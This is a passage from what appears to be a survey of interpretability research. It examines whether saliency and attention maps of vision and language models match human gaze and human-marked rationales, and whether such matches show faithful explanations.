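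In their own experiment, Müller and colleagues kept the network (ResNet-152) and the explanation method (Grad-CAM) fixed and varied what they asked people to do. Twenty-five participants sorted 60 photographs into six categories. Two categories depended on a single object (lighthouse, windmill), two on an arrangement of objects (office, dining room) and two on the landscape as a whole (desert, wheat field). Participants first sorted the photographs while a camera tracked their eyes, then again while deliberately looking at the most relevant areas, and a third time while outlining the relevant area with the mouse.

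Each table cell gives the overlap between the brightest 5% of the human map and the brightest 5% of the Grad-CAM map, followed by the ordinary correlation between the full maps.

| What people did | Single objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked normally | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Looked at relevant areas on purpose | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.28 |
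| Drew an outline | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.55 |

The Grad-CAM maps were the same in every row, so the differences within a column come entirely from the human data. For single objects, switching from normal looking to drawing raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.53. For landscapes, the overlap was low in all three tasks, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. Two regions that each cover a random 5% of a picture would overlap by 0.05 on average, so the 0.06 for the drawing task on landscapes is close to chance.

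The result also depends on the choice of score. The network resembled people much more on single objects than on landscapes when measured by overlap, but the kind of picture made no difference when measured by correlation. Müller and colleagues argue that overlap compares the areas that matter most, while correlation compares the maps across the whole picture. If a paper reports only one score, its conclusion could therefore depend on which one it uses.

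The human maps also disagreed with each other. For landscapes, the overlap between where participants normally looked and what they later outlined was only 0.17. Some outlined nearly all of the sand and others an arbitrary patch. Müller and colleagues reject choosing whichever human task best matches the network as circular, since the match is what the comparison is meant to test. They recommend outlining when the relevant area is obvious and eye tracking when it is not, because in the latter case eye-tracking maps vary less between people than outlines do.

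Müller and colleagues produced every Grad-CAM map for the photograph's correct category, even if the network had chosen another. If the network labelled a lighthouse "oil rig", they used the map for "lighthouse". This is reasonable for comparing the evidence that people and networks find for a category, but when the network is wrong, the map does not explain its output, which limits what these scores can show about explanations.

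Müller and colleagues also warn that dark areas mean different things in the two kinds of map. A dark corner in a person's map means that the person never looked there and saw it only vaguely. The network processes that corner as thoroughly as the rest of the picture, so a dark corner in its map means only that the corner did not raise the score for that category. With Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, the corner may even have lowered the score.

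Bright areas on a map can also mislead, because they show where the relevant information is but not how the network uses it. Convolutional networks tend to rely more on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Maps for a person and a network might therefore overlap perfectly on a windmill, even though the person recognised it by its outline and the network by the texture of its walls.

### Captioning models and human gaze

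In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with tighter control over the models. They trained four models to write captions for photographs, using the same training data and settings for each. Each model has an encoder, which turns the photograph into a grid of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption word by word and computes attention weights over the patches for each word. The encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder is either an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word, or a Transformer, the design behind current language models.

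Christian and colleagues made the human maps by tracking the eyes of 49 people as they looked at 200 photographs. In the describing task, 22 people said what the whole scene contained. In the social task, the other 27 picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. Each model had a version trained for each task.

The models with LSTM decoders reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling, and those with Transformer decoders reached 47% to 74%. The Transformers did worse even though Christian and colleagues used the attention map that best matched human gaze, out of the 32 that a Transformer decoder produces.

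The percentages sound high because they are relative to the agreement between people, which is low. Two people doing the describing task had an average rank correlation of only 0.248, so the best model's 89% is a correlation of 0.222. A model could also score above this human ceiling. If each person's map is a shared pattern plus personal noise, a map of the shared pattern alone would correlate with each person's map at about √0.248, or 0.50. The best model's correlation is less than half of that.

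The LSTM maps, which matched human gaze best, would also make poor explanations for a reader. People concentrated their attention on the equivalent of about 18 of the 196 patches in the social task and 26 in the describing task. The LSTM maps were spread over about 195, so they would look almost uniformly grey. They scored well because rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches, not on how much they differ. Christian and colleagues also suggest that a diffuse map may score better because it covers the places people glance at while exploring a new picture.

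LSTM maps also changed little with the task. Maps of the same photograph in the two tasks correlated at 0.75 to 0.77 for the LSTM decoders, 0.66 for people and about 0.35 for the Transformers. The Transformer maps were sharper but matched people's gaze less closely. Which decoder seems more "human-like" therefore depends on whether a researcher measures sharpness, change with the task or similarity to human gaze.

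A central map again did well against the trained models. Christian and colleagues built this map for each photograph by averaging where people had looked in the other 199, without using anything from inside a model. In the describing task it reached 94% of the ceiling, above all four trained models. In the social task, a plain outline of the people in the photograph, which also uses nothing from inside a model, reached 98% and beat every trained model.

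Christian and colleagues then used partial correlation to control for the central map, and recomputed the human ceiling the same way. The four models' scores fell to between 36% and 68% of that ceiling. The best model in the describing task dropped from 89% to 54%. All four still matched human gaze better than chance, so their attention weights carry information about what is in each photograph. A standard predictor of visual salience dropped from 92% to 21% in the describing task because its maps were nearly identical to the central map. Because this correction keeps all 200 photographs, it is more informative than the selection in VQA-HAT.

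Of two much larger models, Molmo 7B-D kept 89% of the ceiling in the describing task after the correction, while Qwen3.5 9B kept only 32%. So size and training on large amounts of data do not reliably lead to human-like attention weights.

Christian and colleagues were studying human gaze, not grading explanations. They wanted to know which parts of a model's design make its attention weights resemble human attention, and they also used those weights to predict brain activity. Their scores don't measure whether the weights explain the captions, so the 89% is not evidence that an LSTM captioner's attention weights are a good explanation.

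### Opposite results on the same dataset

Two studies have since used VQA-HAT with newer models and found correlations of opposite sign. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, reported rank correlations of −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, reported +0.250 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

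The studies differ in their methods as well as their models. Xing and colleagues search for a mask over the photograph. Blurring the area under the mask should make the model's answer much less probable, and blurring everything else instead should make the answer probable again. Their method also rewards small masks, so it tends to mark only a small area. Shen's method, GLIMPSE, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive products, combines them across layers with more emphasis on later ones, and averages the result over the words of the answer. Shen also used only open-ended questions with at least three human maps, and averaged those maps.

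Small masks affect the scores. Xing and colleagues also measured overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) and found values of about 0.01. If a mask covered 1% of a photograph and lay entirely inside a human region covering 30%, it would score only 0.03. Small mask size does not explain the negative rank correlations, but when most of a map is close to zero, tiny differences between unimportant pixels determine most of the ranks. Shen similarly objects that the negative result may come from a method that rewards "pixelated sparsity".

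Shen's own results vary widely with the method used to produce the map. With Qwen2.5-VL held fixed, the rank correlation ranged from −0.153 to +0.250 across six methods. Grad-CAM scored 0.020 and the plain attention weights 0.015. Removing GLIMPSE's extra emphasis on later layers lowered its score from +0.250 to −0.167. Changing the method can therefore shift the score almost as much as the gap between the two studies, so we can't tell from that gap whether Qwen2.5-VL resembles people more than the LLaVA models do.

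Shen goes further and concludes that such models "aren't intrinsically misaligned", only viewed through the wrong explanation method. The correlations alone cannot support this, because they show only that one method produces maps more like people's. To infer that this method is the right one, we have to assume that the model uses the same regions as people. Shen also reports the settings that gave the best scores, which favours GLIMPSE in a comparison with human maps. The score of +0.250 is about what the models of 2016 achieved. The central blob scored 0.458 on the full validation set, but Shen gives no score for it on the smaller one.

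Elsewhere, the paper calls alignment with human attention an "objective benchmark for interpretability", but concedes that a high score does not guarantee a faithful explanation and that a faithful explanation can score low. In one example, the question was what type of tennis court a photograph showed. People uncovered the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered "clay", and the surface is better evidence for that than the player. Xing and colleagues similarly hold that where a model focuses is a fact about the model and need not match where people look.

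Shen therefore added a faithfulness test, which removed patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence in its answer fell. GLIMPSE did better than the other five methods, but the human attention maps did slightly better than GLIMPSE. The human maps also came first when Shen ran the test in reverse, restoring patches to a blurred photograph. This is the best evidence here in favour of human maps. People had no access to Qwen2.5-VL, yet the areas they uncovered mattered to its answers at least as much as those picked out by any method. On questions of this kind, the model seems on average to depend on much the same evidence as people do. But it took the removal test to show this, and what holds on average may not hold in an individual case such as the clay court.

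A model can also produce a human-like map simply because it is asked for one. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) showed 4,887 photographs to Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 and asked them to list the points they would examine, either to find a named object or to remember the scene. Neither model had been trained on gaze data for these tasks. When the object was in the photograph, the points had an average correlation of 0.73 (Qwen) and 0.70 (Gemma) with the fixations of people searching for it. When it was absent, the correlations were still 0.45 and 0.40, so the models could also predict where people would expect to find it.

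Zhang also built maps from the same models' attention weights. These matched people less well, even though Zhang had chosen the layers for their match with human gaze on a separate set of photographs. The listed points answer a question about where to look, so they do not show what determined any other answer, and Zhang warns that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism. A model that can predict human gaze this well could attach a convincing map to almost any answer, so resemblance to gaze is weaker evidence than it was in 2016.

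### Eye movements in reading

Researchers can make the same comparison for text, using the time people spend looking at each word instead of a map over a picture. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used eye-movement recordings from 12 native English speakers, who read film reviews to judge whether they were positive and Wikipedia sentences to identify relations between the people and things mentioned. They compared these recordings with three widely used language models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5.

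The match between a model and human readers again depended on how Brandl and colleagues extracted the scores. On 48 of the Wikipedia sentences, the average attention weights in BERT's last layer had a correlation of 0.12 with reading times. Attention flow, which traces how much attention can pass from word to word through all the layers, had a correlation of 0.62. Training BERT further on either task made no real difference to the match.

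Reading has a simple baseline comparable to the central blob. People look longer at rare words, so a list of word frequencies, which involves no model and ignores the rest of the sentence, had a correlation of 0.49 with readers' gaze on the same 48 sentences. On the film reviews, it matched readers better than any of the language models did.

Brandl and colleagues also checked whether the more human-like scores picked out the words most useful to a model. They took versions of BERT trained for each task, fed them words in order of importance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. The best orderings came from two small networks trained only for the task, whose scores had matched human gaze weakly or moderately. These orderings beat every ordering based on attention flow, which had matched gaze far better. On the Wikipedia sentences, only the two small networks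 gave a better ordering than human gaze. The scores most like human gaze were therefore not the best at identifying useful words. However, the test measures how well words lead BERT to the right label, so it does not establish which words BERT relied on when it read the full sentence.

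## What a model's attention map represents, and what follows if it resembles a person's

Many of the comparisons with human gaze used attention weights as the network's map. These comparisons can reveal something about why the network produced its output only if the weights show what determined that output. Two 2019 papers with contradictory titles tested this on text classifiers.

### Different weights, same output

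Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied classifiers that use an LSTM to read a text in both directions. The LSTM turns each word t into a list of numbers h_t, and the network averages these lists using the attention weights α_t. A final layer converts the average into a probability:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

where θ holds the final layer's weights and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. If a high attention weight means that a word is responsible for the output, two things should follow. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should give a different output.

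Neither held reliably. Jain and Wallace found that the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey or baseball. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, both figures rose to about 0.65. They also measured how much the output changed when they deleted each word. On nearly every dataset, this measure agreed more closely with the gradients than with attention.

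They then kept the rest of the network fixed and changed only the attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for the most different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet both gave an output of 0.01. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, where changing the weights changed the output considerably, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

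The formula shows how such different weights can give the same output. The score at position t is s_t = θ · h_t, and the scores used here are invented. An LSTM carries information from word to word, so every position in a scathing review may record that the review is negative. If every s_t is −4.6, the output is 0.01 whatever the weights are. If each position instead recorded only its own word, with a score of −9.2 for "waste" and 0 for every other word, a weight of 0.5 on "waste" would again give 0.01, but moving that weight to "was" would raise the output to 0.5. Attention weights apply to positions, so highlighting the word at position t can mislead when h_t also carries information about other words.

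### The reply and the two definitions

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text and had not shown that any network would produce them. The average film review in the data had 179 words and the network's output was a single number, so it was also unsurprising that many weightings gave the same output.

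Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by forcing all the weights to be equal. On news articles, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Finding other weights that give the same output proves little about attention in general on a dataset like the news articles, where equal weights work almost as well.

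They next trained a complete network to imitate the original network's outputs with different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the new network, b is the original, TVD is the difference between their outputs, KL is a measure of how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. On film reviews, the outputs differed by only 0.014 on average, and the new network classified as well as the original. Its attention weights were 0.405 from the original ones on a scale that ends at about 0.69. A real network can therefore produce quite different weights with nearly the same outputs, although the weights were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found.

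In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and trained it on the same tasks. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review texts | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
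| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were not arbitrary, since they helped a different network more than its own learned weights did. This shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the LSTM classifier relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the importance that the weights capture as "not model-dependent", whereas a correct explanation has to be about one particular model.

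Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want a faithful one. If very different weights fit the same output, the weights alone cannot show why the model produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this requirement for faithful explanations, but they also cite definitions on which an explanation only has to be a plausible reconstruction of a decision. On those definitions, a second explanation does not make the first one false, and researchers need to ask people how plausible each is, which neither paper did.

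Jain and Wallace have the stronger case on faithfulness. A high attention weight does not by itself show that a word determined the output. This does not mean attention weights are always wrong, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and word deletion are not ground truth either. Irrelevant words may also have lowered the correlations Jain and Wallace found, because a rank correlation counts the order of unimportant words.

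### Attention after the dispute

Researchers responded partly by modifying attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to make the weights sparser, guide them during training, and account for the size of the vectors they multiply. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why it matters whether attention is faithful when other methods already measure importance. The existence of those methods is a good reason not to choose attention by default, though they need checking too.

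*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested in experiments with people whether attention-based explanations improved their understanding of a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. These experiments measured whether the explanations were useful to people, not whether they were faithful to the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still treated the debate over whether attention can serve as an explanation as unresolved, and noted that both original positions rested mainly on experiments.

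Current models have no single attention map, because they compute attention many times in many layers. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining attention weights in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. It deleted the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured the model's confidence in its original answer, on a scale where 100 is the intact picture and 0 a blank one. Confidence fell to 84 with maps of the raw attention weights, and to 71 with the paper's own maps, which combine each weight with the direct effect of the attended content on the output word. On this test, attention weights are useful as part of an explanation but explain the answer poorly on their own.

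### Two claims that a match could support

When a model's attention map resembles a human one, researchers may conclude that the model reasons like people or that the map describes the model correctly. These are separate conclusions, and the first depends on the second.

Suppose a map for the husky photograph highlights the face, as people do. We can conclude that the network also used the face only if we assume that the map correctly shows what the network used. A map can resemble the human record without showing what a network used, as the central blob did when it matched human attention on VQA-HAT more closely than the models' attention weights did.

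Shen reasoned in the other direction, which requires assuming that the network uses the same regions as people. Someone who doesn't know whether that is true or whether the attention map is accurate cannot use one match to establish both, because each conclusion would be the evidence for the other.

Even a correct map supports only a limited claim that a network reasons like people, because two observers can use the same region differently. One might use a windmill's outline, for example, and the other its texture. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, therefore tested both where the important features are and how people and networks use them.

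### ClickMe and the fall in alignment

Fel and colleagues took most of their human maps from ClickMe, an online game. A player selects the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and a neural network, VGG16, tries to name the object from those parts alone. Players may therefore have learned to select what helped VGG16 rather than what would help a person. The human map records how often players selected each pixel. ClickMe covers 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. Fel and colleagues also used 200 maps from an earlier game, Clicktionary, in which both players were people.

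They used plain gradients for the networks' maps, which they could compute in the same way for all 84 networks without adjusting any settings. They divided the rank correlation between each network's maps and the human maps by the human ceiling, the correlation of 0.66 between the maps from two halves of the players.

DenseNet121 matched people best, with 38% alignment. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate network, labelled 85.8% of photographs correctly but was only 22% aligned with people. BagNet33 had the same alignment with 63% accuracy. A single map, made by averaging the human maps and used for every photograph, did at least as well as half of the 84 networks. A preference for the centre therefore again accounts for much of these scores.

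These figures alone do not show that accurate networks use less human-like evidence, because the gradient maps may describe newer networks less well. Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on the networks' maps. They hid most of each photograph behind noise and revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players considered important. The 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the photograph contained an animal, and the networks classified the same images. Fel and colleagues then compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and networks as more pixels became visible.

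More accurate networks again resembled people less. This result is better evidence about reasoning than the gradient maps are, because it comes from comparing decisions. However, it is limited to one quick task, and noise may disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the features it normally uses.

### Later evidence on the trend

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of networks. Alignment with ClickMe rose with accuracy up to the accuracy of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image meant to cause errors), and fell sharply among more accurate networks. The paper also reports how well the networks' internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. In one benchmark, the predictions improved until networks reached about 70%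 accuracy on ImageNet, then worsened. The neural comparison doesn't use saliency maps, so bad maps can't explain this decline. But it measures similarity to neural activity, not whether a network uses the same evidence as a person to choose a label.

In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that saliency maps were of little use for understanding models in complex cases. Fel considers two possible reasons, that the models may not reason like people or that the maps may reveal too little. A low alignment score does not rule out either one.

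*Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, gives a reason to be careful about the size of the trend. They compared 195 ImageNet classifiers with boxes drawn around the objects. Transformers divide a picture into patches, so their gradient maps often highlighted rectangular areas. These maps scored lower than maps for convolutional networks, and Bang and colleagues conclude that scores for the two designs are not directly comparable. Someone comparing older convolutional networks with newer Transformers could therefore mistake a change in the maps for a change in reasoning. ConvNext's low score is harder to explain this way, because ConvNext is a convolutional network.

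Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided this problem by using one network design throughout. They varied how much training rewarded correct labels and how much it rewarded learning what pictures generally look like. A mixture of the two aims gave the best alignment with ClickMe, so alignment can change even when the design doesn't. They write that the benchmark "measures which visual evidence [the model] uses", but that is true only if the maps are correct. Their experiment did not test whether alignment falls as accuracy rises.

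These results are not fully independent of the original study, because Thomas Serre co-wrote that study and the 2025 and 2026 papers, and supervised Fel's thesis. Several kinds of measurement support the trend, but most of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

### Choosing a model by its alignment

Bang and colleagues propose comparing equally accurate models by their explanation alignment, which is the average match between a model's saliency maps and human-marked regions over a whole dataset. One version measures how much the regions overlap. Another, the pointing game, checks only whether the map's brightest point falls inside the human-marked region.

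One test used images of handwritten digits with a small coloured square added. The first network was trained on images where the square's colour always identified the digit, and the second on images where the colour was random. Both labelled at least 98% of digits correctly when the colours matched the digits. The brightest point of the gradient map fell on the digit 69.9% of the time for the second network, but only 4.8% of the time for the first. For the first network, it fell on the square 93.7% of the time, and accuracy dropped to 46.1% when the colours no longer matched the digits.

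The low alignment score correctly indicated a problem here, and the fall in accuracy was independent evidence that the map was right. Without such evidence, we could not rule out a bad map as the cause of a low score.

A test on photographs of smiling faces gave a less clear result. Bang and colleagues trained one network on data in which hair colour predicted smiling and another on balanced data. The brightest point fell on the mouth 0% of the time for the biased network and 26.3% of the time for the unbiased one. A developer who had only the unbiased network might have considered 26.3% a failure.

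They then trained three copies of a network on balanced data. All three were 92% to 93% accurate, but their maps had the brightest point on the mouth 84.0%, 0.2% and 39.0% of the time. For the copy with 0.2%, the brightest point was most often on the nose. If the maps are correct, the copies learned different ways to recognise a smile, and a score based only on the mouth would give a low score to a legitimate method. Bang and colleagues suggest using several human regions for this reason.

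Overlap scores also depend on the explanation method. Across the ImageNet classifiers, they ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient maps and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Higher alignment did not predict which networks would adapt better to another image collection. Measuring alignment is a reasonable way to find models that need investigation, but a high score does not establish that a model uses the right evidence.

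### Training a model to have human-like maps

Fel and colleagues went further and made alignment part of training. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for differences between a network's gradient map g and the human map φ. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, training minimises

λ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + L

where P_i makes a progressively coarser version of a map, z rescales it to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ⁺ keeps only the above-average areas, L is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and λ sets the importance of matching people.

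Training a vision transformer to match its maps to ClickMe raised their alignment from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy also improved by about 4%. The higher alignment does not by itself show that the network reasons differently, because the training rewarded alignment. A network can learn to produce a better-looking map without relying less on the wrong feature.

A gradient map can shift away from a feature that the network still relies on. Suppose a husky detector's score for "wolf" is σ(10(s − 0.5)), where s is the amount of snow, from 0 to 1. In full snow the score is 0.993 and its gradient with respect to snow is about 0.066. If training makes the response steeper, σ(20(s − 0.5)), the score in full snow rises to almost exactly 1 and the gradient falls to about 0.0009, because a small change in snow now barely affects the score. If the gradient at the animal's face stays the same, the bright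 part of the map moves from the snow to the face. Yet removing all the snow still takes the score from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network to have a very different attention map from the original network's, and its outputs barely changed. Their training rewarded distance from the original map, but the same kind of training could reward similarity to a human one.

Other results give better evidence that harmonizing changed more than the map. In the experiment with partly hidden photographs, harmonized networks made decisions more like people's, although training had not rewarded this. When two of the designs were trained with the same recipe but without human maps, they only matched their published accuracy, so the recipe alone does not explain their gains. Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonized networks responded to adversarial attacks more like people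 and better predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons. A change confined to the gradient map would probably not do all this. Some of the benefit may still have come from making the gradients less scattered, and not from the particular regions that people selected.

### Saliency-R1 and the missing control

Gong and colleagues applied the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a picture. Their training data included a box around the region relevant to each question. The model generated several responses, and training favoured those with higher rewards for a correct answer, the required format, and saliency inside the box. The saliency reward was

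(saliency inside the box) / (saliency over the whole picture)

For the resulting model, Saliency-R1, 30.1% of the saliency on held-out pictures fell inside the box, compared with 19.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A version trained without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so less than half of the increase came from the reward. In a small study, 12 volunteers also found the new maps more convincing, rating them 4.5 out of 5 against 3.6, but these ratings don't show that the maps were more accurate.

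Gong and colleagues treat high alignment between the saliency map and the boxes as a sign of faithful reasoning. But the boxes mark the region relevant to the task, which may not be the region the model used. If a model answered from the background and its map correctly highlighted the background, the saliency reward would be low. Training might then teach the model to use the right region, or only to produce a map that highlights it.

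The benchmark results give some support to the more favourable reading. Saliency-R1 scored an average of 1.5 percentage points higher across nine benchmarks than the version without the saliency reward. More than half of the total gain came from SalBench, a test of spotting the odd item out, so the improvement was less broad than the average suggests. Higher accuracy also doesn't show by itself which part of a picture the model used.

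The noise test addresses that question more directly. Gong and colleagues added noise to either the relevant region or the background and measured accuracy. They report that Saliency-R1 lost more accuracy from noise in the relevant region, and less from noise in the background, than the original model did. The column headings in their results appear to be in the wrong order, because as printed, stronger noise reduces accuracy less. The table below uses the order that makes most sense of the figures and shows how many percentage points each model lost relative to its accuracy on clean pictures.

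| Noise | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, relevant region | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Stronger, relevant region | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Weaker, background | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Stronger, background | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The larger losses in the relevant region suggest that Saliency-R1 does depend on it more. The figures do not show the smaller losses from background noise that Gong and colleagues describe, even with the headings as printed. The test also compares Saliency-R1 with a model that had none of the additional training, so any greater dependence on the relevant region could come from the other parts of that training.

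The natural control is to run the noise test on the version trained without the saliency reward. Another is to train a version with the same reward but randomly placed boxes, which Gong and colleagues did not do. If random boxes improved accuracy as much as human ones, the benefit would not come from directing the model to the right evidence. For the harmonizer, the equivalent would be to train on human maps from other photographs.

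Researchers would then have to compare the models by changing the pictures, without using the maps that training had rewarded. If training on human maps made a wolf detector rely on the animal, its labels should change less often than the control models' labels when researchers replace the snow, and more often when they alter the animal. If training changed only the map, the labels would still depend on the snow, even with the husky's face highlighted.

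## Regions and words marked by people as the correct answer

Researchers were already using boxes like these to test explanations before Gong and colleagues used them for training. They ask people to mark a rationale, the region or words that justify an answer, and then score an explanation by how much it overlaps with the marks. People choose a rationale deliberately, whereas gaze data record where they happened to look. Researchers can also reuse rationales to test a new explanation method without recruiting new volunteers.

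### Three overlap scores

The pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the object, comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The result is

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

averaged over the kinds of object. The original rules were lenient. In one of the two photograph collections the target was a box around the object, not its outline, and a pixel up to 15 pixels outside the target still counted. The researchers made each map for an object known to be in the photograph, even if the network had mislabelled it. The purpose was to compare how well different maps locate an object in a crowded scene, and the test suits that purpose.

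Always pointing at the centre of the picture, without using a network, scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, which has smaller objects. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) later reported 86.6% for Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2007, only 17.1 points higher than the central point. On the harder photographs, which had a small target and at least one other kind of object, Grad-CAM scored 74.0% and the central point 42.4%.

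Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap score that Xing and colleagues used:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the region that the explanation marks and B is the region that the person marked. Like the Dice score, it runs from 0 to 1. A saliency map has no sharp edge, so researchers first have to choose a brightness above which a pixel counts as marked.

For text, the usual score is token F1. Precision P is the share of the explanation's words that the person also marked, recall R is the share of the person's words that the explanation found, and

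F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the Dice score applied to words. An invented film review reads, "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden, but the music is lovely." A person marks six words, "plot is dull" and "acting is wooden", as the reasons for calling it negative. An explanation of a classifier's "negative" label marks "dull", "wooden" and "music". Two of its three words are among the person's six, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/6 and F1 is 0.44. Without "music", F1 would still be only 0.50, because the person marked whole phrases and the explanation marked single words.

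### The husky again

If the husky photograph were a grid of 100 squares, the husky might fill 30 of them. The classifier relies on the snow, so a faithful map might mark 40 squares of snow, two of which overlap the husky's 30. The map's IoU with the husky's outline would be 2/68, or 0.03. It would fail the pointing game unless its brightest pixel lay on snow inside the husky's bounding box, for instance between the legs.

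An ordinary dog detector's output could also be presented as the explanation. The detector marks 33 squares, 27 of them on the husky, so its IoU is 27/36, or 0.75, and it scores a hit in the pointing game. But it never runs the classifier, so it would draw the same map whether the classifier used the snow, the husky or the colour of the sky.

These figures are invented, but the 2016 paper describes a real case much like the snow map. The map for a sink highlighted the faucet. The paper counts this as a typical failure and attributes it to faucets and sinks often occurring together. If that explanation is right, the network had learned to use the faucet and the map correctly showed this. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) recognises the problem. Its method is partly meant to uncover spurious correlations, and the paper gives this as a reason not to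 expect especially good results at pointing.

An unfaithful explanation can score well on such tests even if the model does use the object, so Wang and Wang are too optimistic in expecting it to score low. For example, if a classifier used only the husky's ears, a map with its brightest point on the tail would still score a hit.

### Benchmarks built from people's marks

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) collected human annotations of 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. For each photograph, ten online workers circled the areas that explained the object. For each text, ten workers selected the words that best represented its topic or the reviewer's opinion. Adding up the ten sets of annotations gives a graded standard, in which an animal's face tends to count for more than the rest of its body.

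To correct for unsteady hands, they then removed everything outside the object's exact outline. This also removes areas that workers marked on purpose. If all ten workers had circled the rails because rails help to identify a train, the finished standard would not include the rails.

Mohseni and colleagues tried the standard on Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Scores against the graded marks correlated at 0.896 with scores against plain outlines of the animals. When 200 other workers rated the maps from 1 to 10, their ratings correlated at 0.428 with the graded-mark scores and 0.268 with the outline scores. Graded marks therefore match people's opinions better than outlines do, but not closely. The raters preferred Grad-CAM's smooth maps to LIME's blocky ones. They also objected more to a missed part of the animal than to highlighted background, which is a weakness in their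 ratings because highlighted background reveals when a classifier relies on snow.

Mohseni and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful, and say that their benchmark does not measure this. Under that assumption, a low score counts against the network rather than Grad-CAM.

For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with human rationales, on tasks from judging film reviews to reading reports of medical trials. Some of the models they tested are selector-and-predictor classifiers of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg examined. DeYoung and colleagues treat the words these models select as faithful by construction, so they scored only how well those words agree with the human rationales.

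One such model learned to select passages from film reviews without any human marks. It labelled reviews better than the other three selecting models in the comparison, but its token F1 was only 0.322. It got 0.012 on a stricter score, which counts a selected passage as correct only if its IoU with a marked passage exceeds 0.5. In the invented review, "dull" has an IoU of 1/3 with "plot is dull", so an explanation that found exactly the right adjectives would get zero on the stricter score.

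Training the selector on human marks can greatly increase agreement with them without making the model much better at its task. On e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the stricter agreement score rose from 0.261 to 0.693, while the F1 score for the labels rose from 0.903 to 0.917.

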